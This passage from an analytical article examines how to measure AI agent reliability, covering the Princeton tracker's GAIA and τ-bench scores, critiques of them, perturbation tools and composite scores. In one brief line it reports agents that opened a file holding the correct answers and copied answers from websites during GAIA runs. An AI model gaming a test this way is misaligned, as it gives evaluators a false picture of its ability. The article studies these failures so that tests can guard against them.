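Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes it easier for an agent to behave steadily, while the open web used in GAIA gives it many more ways to go wrong.

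Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* has the newest scores. Average accuracy over the two benchmarks ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and average reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The table compares an early model with two recent ones. Its data come from the university's result pages *Benchmark* (for GAIA), *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

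| Test and model | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Robustness to rewording | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA: Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| GAIA: GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| GAIA: GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| τ-bench: Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.70 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
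| τ-bench: GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| τ-bench: GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

GPT-5.5 solved almost twice as many GAIA tasks as GPT-5.2, but its outcome consistency was nearly the same. Its overall score was higher mostly because GPT-5.2 had performed badly when tools failed. Outcome consistency equals 1 minus four times the within-task variance, the same kind of variance that Romanou and colleagues used to measure sensitivity to wording. For GPT-5.5 on GAIA, the within-task variance is 0.10 out of a total of 0.234, so about 43% of the variation in its results came from differences between runs of the same task with identical instructions.

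Calibration improved much more than discrimination. On GAIA, GPT-5.5's calibration score was more than twice Claude 3 Haiku's, but its discrimination score was only slightly higher, and below GPT-5.2's. The most accurate agent on GAIA, which solved 79.2% of the tasks, had a discrimination score of just 0.57. An agent can be well calibrated and still unable to tell its successes from its failures. For example, an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence after every one is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its ratings to decide which results to check.

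Agents also tended to take the same kinds of action in each run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways. The newest models broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

### How solid are the Princeton scores?

The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy compares two scales with different starting points. Reliability rises from 0.69 to 0.87 between the lowest- and highest-scoring agents, which looks small next to the rise in accuracy, but the shortfall from a perfect 1 shrinks by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.13. The individual measures give a clearer result than the total, because outcome consistency on GAIA did stay flat between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

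The measures may not be independent of one another, a possibility raised in an outside review on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints. At least one measure, predictability, largely repeats accuracy. Across the 15 agents, its published scores have a correlation of 0.93 with accuracy, compared with 0.54 for consistency. The formula partly explains this. An agent that always reports its true average success rate scores 0.79 if it succeeds on 70% of tasks and 0.91 if it succeeds on 90%, although it is no better at spotting its own failures in the second case.

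Consistency has the opposite weakness, since an agent that fails every time scores well on it. Claude 3 Haiku has the highest outcome consistency in the table, 0.84 on GAIA, because it almost never succeeds there. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but argue that current agents are far from that point. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks is much easier to use than one that has a 60% chance of solving each task.

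The τ-bench scores depend on few tasks. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% corresponds to 62 successes in 78 attempts, which fits 26 tasks with three runs each, although the paper describes five runs. Its outcome consistency score then implies that five of the 26 tasks had mixed results, compared with six for GPT-5.2, so the whole improvement in consistency comes from one task. Using only three runs also makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0 for consistency, but with three runs per task it would score 0.33 on average.

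The near-perfect scores for coping with tool faults are also weak evidence of robustness. The software selects 20% of tool calls for a fault but, according to the published outline of the code, then automatically retries each of those calls up to three times, so only about a tenth of the faults, or 2% of all calls, would reach the agent.

The PREreview reviewer also objects to the equal weights in the overall score, the use of the agent's own confidence ratings, and a judge model whose assessments of harm nobody has fully validated. Rabanser and colleagues reply that ordinary users of commercial models have no other way to get a confidence rating. They acknowledge the problem with the judge and plan to validate the safety measures against human judgments. They had also corrected the consistency formula after outsiders found that an earlier version gave 0 to every task with mixed results.

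### What a combined test would need

The Princeton study covers consistency and robustness well, but it doesn't measure abstention, and neither benchmark compares familiar with unfamiliar material. One test that covered changed inputs, hallucination and distribution shift would need at least six things.

- **New questions.** Models must not have seen the answers in training, and agents must not be able to find them during the test. Princeton University had to close three leaks in its GAIA software. The correct answers were in a file that the agent could open, folder names revealed which benchmark it was taking, and some agents went straight to websites with copies of the answers.
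- **Several checked wordings of each question.** A person should confirm that every version has the same answer and is equally difficult. One of the Princeton team's sample questions asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A published paraphrase begins "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right?" and then asks about Paris, so it solves half of the task for the agent.
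- **Questions that a model should not answer.** These include questions with a false premise, questions that leave out a necessary fact, and questions about things that nobody knows. Each needs an answerable twin, so that a model can't score well by declining everything.
- **Matched familiar and unfamiliar material.** The two sets should differ only in the shift under study, such as a new law, and a control group should answer both.
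- **Repeated runs of identical prompts.** These supply the noise floor for every comparison between wordings.
- **Graders checked against people.** The check has to cover each condition separately, because a grader that works well on short, tidy answers may fail on long ones.

The test should record whether each answer is correct, wrong or an abstention, and tell the model how large the penalty for errors is.

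Existing tests most often leave out questions that call for a refusal, and current models do badly on them. In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested models that take both images and text on 2,170 questions. In the category for failures to refuse, GPT-5 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 68.5%, and several open models had a rate of 100%. The models' overall rates were between about 26% and 47%, so an average over all questions would hide most of this weakness.

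### Making perturbations comparable

Studies that test models on typos may use very different kinds of typos. Romanou and colleagues misspelled about half of the words in a question, while Zhu and colleagues changed one letter in a tenth of them. If one model loses nine points in one study and another model loses five in another, the difference may come entirely from the software that made the typos.

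*perturber* (Tran, 2026) is a shared tool for solving this problem. The software, from IBM Research, has a catalogue of 68 named perturbations, from doubled spaces to swapped synonyms, and each request applies exactly one. The researcher specifies the text, the perturbation, its settings and a seed (a number that fixes the random choices). The same request always produces the same altered text, whether the software runs locally or over a network, so two laboratories can give their models identical typos by publishing one line of settings.

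Researchers can combine perturbations by applying each one to the output of the previous one, but the order matters. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", while merging them first gives "Helloworld". A study therefore has to report the order of the perturbations as well as their names.

Tran also measured how often each family of perturbations preserves meaning, using an open Llama model as the judge and 313 pairs of texts. Changes to formatting and padding always passed, and changes to words passed in 74% of ratings. The perturbations meant for robustness tests averaged 67%, compared with 15% for a control group that deliberately changes the content. Some families scored low for understandable reasons, such as the judge treating an added persona as a new message. Even so, a perturbation from the catalogue may still change the meaning of a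 particular question. The judge isn't fully reliable either, since it accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France".

The guarantee of identical output doesn't cover paraphrases, because a language model writes them and may word them differently next time. Laboratories that want to compare results on paraphrases have to share the finished texts. They also need the same questions, prompts and grading, which perturber doesn't supply. It does remove one source of disagreement between studies, which is useful because small effects are easy to miss. In Tran's own preview of a larger study, swapping easily confused words changed around fifty of each model's answers but hardly changed its accuracy.

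### Why the conditions have to be crossed

A test could measure typos, hallucination and unfamiliar material one after another and report three scores. This would miss failures that occur only when two conditions coincide. The following invented results are for a chatbot that gets 100 questions in each of four conditions:

| Condition | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old law, clean spelling | 80 | 5 | 15 |
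| Old law, typos | 79 | 6 | 15 |
| New law, clean spelling | 60 | 8 | 32 |
| New law, typos | 60 | 30 | 10 |

A customer who makes typos while asking about the new law gets a wrong answer 30% of the time. Three separate tests would miss this because they would cover only the first three rows. Typos alone add one wrong answer and the new law alone adds three, so the chatbot would seem safe. Accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem even if the test included the fourth row. The typos make the chatbot guess wrong where it would otherwise have abstained, so its accuracy on the new law stays at 60%.

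Zhou and colleagues combined two of these conditions by measuring hallucination after changing the images and the text. They searched automatically for the combinations of changes that caused the most hallucination. The hallucination rate rose from 28.2% to 34.2% for GPT-5.2 and from 29.8% to 36.5% for the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The higher rates are closer to worst cases than to typical use. The changes also made the average prompt about 17 times longer, so the added length may explain part of the rise.

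Their measure cannot show whether the models abstained less. Qwen's reported accuracy fell from 70.2% to 63.5%. At each stage, its accuracy and hallucination rate add up to 100%, so the hallucination rate is the share of answers that didn't count as accurate, with no separate category for abstentions.

The grader is another source of doubt. It agreed with human annotators in 74.1% of cases, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.48. Random grading errors would normally make a real increase look smaller. But Zhou and colleagues report that the grader can penalise long answers and that longer prompts often produce longer answers, so some of the six-point rise could come from this bias. Human checks of the answers to both the original and the altered prompts would show how much.

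Yousefi, Shahi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Impacts of Prompt Perturbation on Reducing Bias and Hallucination* that altered prompts can reduce hallucination. They tested four older models on 40 questions from each of three reasoning tasks. Claude 3 Opus's score on logic puzzles rose from 40.0% to 82.3% when GPT-4 had paraphrased them. However, the researchers inferred hallucination from changes in this score, which combines precision and recall, and didn't check the answers for invented statements. A gain this large suggests that the paraphrases made the puzzles easier to solve or the answers easier to grade, at least as much as it suggests that the model became more truthful.

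*ReliabilityBench* (2026) proposes measuring an agent's reliability as a surface $R(k,\varepsilon,\lambda)$, where $k$ is the number of repeated runs, $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the perturbation and $\lambda$ is the level of tool faults. Each point is one combination of these three conditions, so a reader can see whether a tool fault that is harmless alone causes failures when the request is also badly worded.

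### Spending a fixed number of model calls

Testing every combination of conditions multiplies the number of answers a test needs. An evaluator limited to 6,000 model calls could ask 6,000 questions in one wording each, or 300 questions in 20 wordings each. The better choice depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

With $I$ items in $V$ wordings and one answer to each wording, the standard error of average accuracy is

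$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{I}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{IV}}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance caused by differences in difficulty between items and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance within an item. The product $IV$ is fixed at 6,000, so the second term never changes. Fewer items always make the first term larger. For average accuracy alone, the best plan is therefore to use as many items as possible and only one wording of each.

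Measuring consistency requires the opposite. An invented model always answers 50% of the items correctly, has a 90% chance of answering each wording of another 40% correctly, and always gets the remaining 10% wrong. Its accuracy is 86%, its variance between items is 0.0844, and its variance within items is 0.036. The table shows the expected results for four ways of using the 6,000 calls, with standard errors in percentage points.

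| Items | Wordings per item | Standard error of accuracy | Items correct in every wording | Standard error of that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1 | 0.4 | not measurable | not measurable |
| 1,500 | 4 | 0.8 | 76% | 1.1 |
| 600 | 10 | 1.2 | 64% | 2.0 |
| 300 | 20 | 1.7 | 55% | 2.9 |

A test of 6,000 items with one wording each can't distinguish this invented model from a steady one that always gets 86% of the items right and always fails the other 14%. With ten wordings per item the difference is obvious, because the steady model would still get 86% of the items right in every wording, while the invented model would get only 64%. Using 20 wordings instead of ten widens the gap but also makes the estimate less precise, so it doesn't help further in detecting the inconsistency here.

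Cost is another reason to use fewer questions. At GSM1k's cost of roughly $150 per problem, 600 new problems would cost $90,000 and 6,000 would cost $900,000, probably far more than the model calls. Extra wordings are cheaper to write, but people still have to check them.

A reasonable compromise is 600 items in five wordings, with each wording run twice. Repeating each wording separates the effect of wording from chance, which running ten wordings once each cannot do. If half the items are familiar and half unfamiliar, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy between the two halves is almost five points. An evaluator who expects a smaller difference needs more items. Questions that a model should not answer would also take up part of the test.

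### One score or a profile

A combined test produces dozens of numbers, and most readers want one. Salla, Saravanan and Kota (2026), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, reduce reliability to a Composite Reliability Score, which they calculated for ten open models on five sets of questions. It is the average of three components, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$C = 1-\frac{\text{ECE}}{\text{ECE}_{\max}} \qquad R = 1-\frac{\text{accuracy lost}}{\text{clean accuracy}} \qquad U = \frac{D-0.5}{0.5}$$

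ECE is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and $\text{ECE}_{\max}$ is the largest ECE among the models tested. $R$ is the share of accuracy that a model keeps when its input contains typos, paraphrases or misleading synonyms. $D$ is discrimination in the Princeton study's sense. Salla and colleagues consider a model with a total of 0.8 or more suitable for use with minimal supervision, and one with a total between 0.6 and 0.8 suitable for use with human oversight.

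A single score makes it easy to compare models and gives developers a target that is harder to reach by improving accuracy alone. Salla and colleagues also tried two other sets of weights, and the order of the top three and bottom three models stayed the same. But a composite can treat very different models as equal, as in this invented pair:

| | Calibration $C$ | Robustness $R$ | Discrimination component $U$ | Composite |
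|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Model B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

Model A keeps 90% of its accuracy when customers type badly, but its confidence hardly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A shop would have to check model A's replies against the returns policy, because staff who reviewed only the uncertain ones would miss many errors. Model B loses half of its accuracy when customers type badly, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones much better, with a discrimination of 0.85. Staff could therefore catch many of its errors by reviewing uncertain replies. A spelling correction step might help model B but would not fix model A's main weakness.

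Real agents can have the same reliability score but very different accuracy. On GAIA, two agents in Princeton University's results have an overall reliability of 0.82, but one solves 76.2% of the tasks and the other 25.7%. The Composite Reliability Score also leaves out accuracy, and Salla and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure hallucination directly. Two models with the same composite score could therefore differ greatly in how often they invent an answer.

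Another problem is that the calibration component depends on which other models are in the test. Falcon-7B scores 0 because it has the largest gap between confidence and accuracy, although that gap is only 6.2 percentage points. Adding a worse model would raise Falcon-7B's score even if Falcon-7B behaved exactly the same.

Several of the published composite scores also don't follow from the formulas. Falcon-7B's three components average 0.31, but its printed composite score is 0.52. Mistral-8x22B is the only model rated "high", with a composite score of 0.81. Its printed calibration component is 0.91, but its published calibration gaps give at most 0.60, which would lower its composite score to about 0.7, too low for a "high" rating. Readers can find these errors only because Salla and colleagues published the components separately.

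A profile with a minimum for each measure is a safer basis for choosing a model than an average, because a good result on one measure can't compensate for a dangerous result on another. For example, a model with perfect calibration and robustness would reach a composite of 0.8 even if its discrimination were only 0.70. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before they let an agent work outside a trial. The shop could likewise set a limit on wrong answers about returns for each combination of law and spelling, reject any model that exceeds it in any combination, and choose among the rest by accuracy or price.
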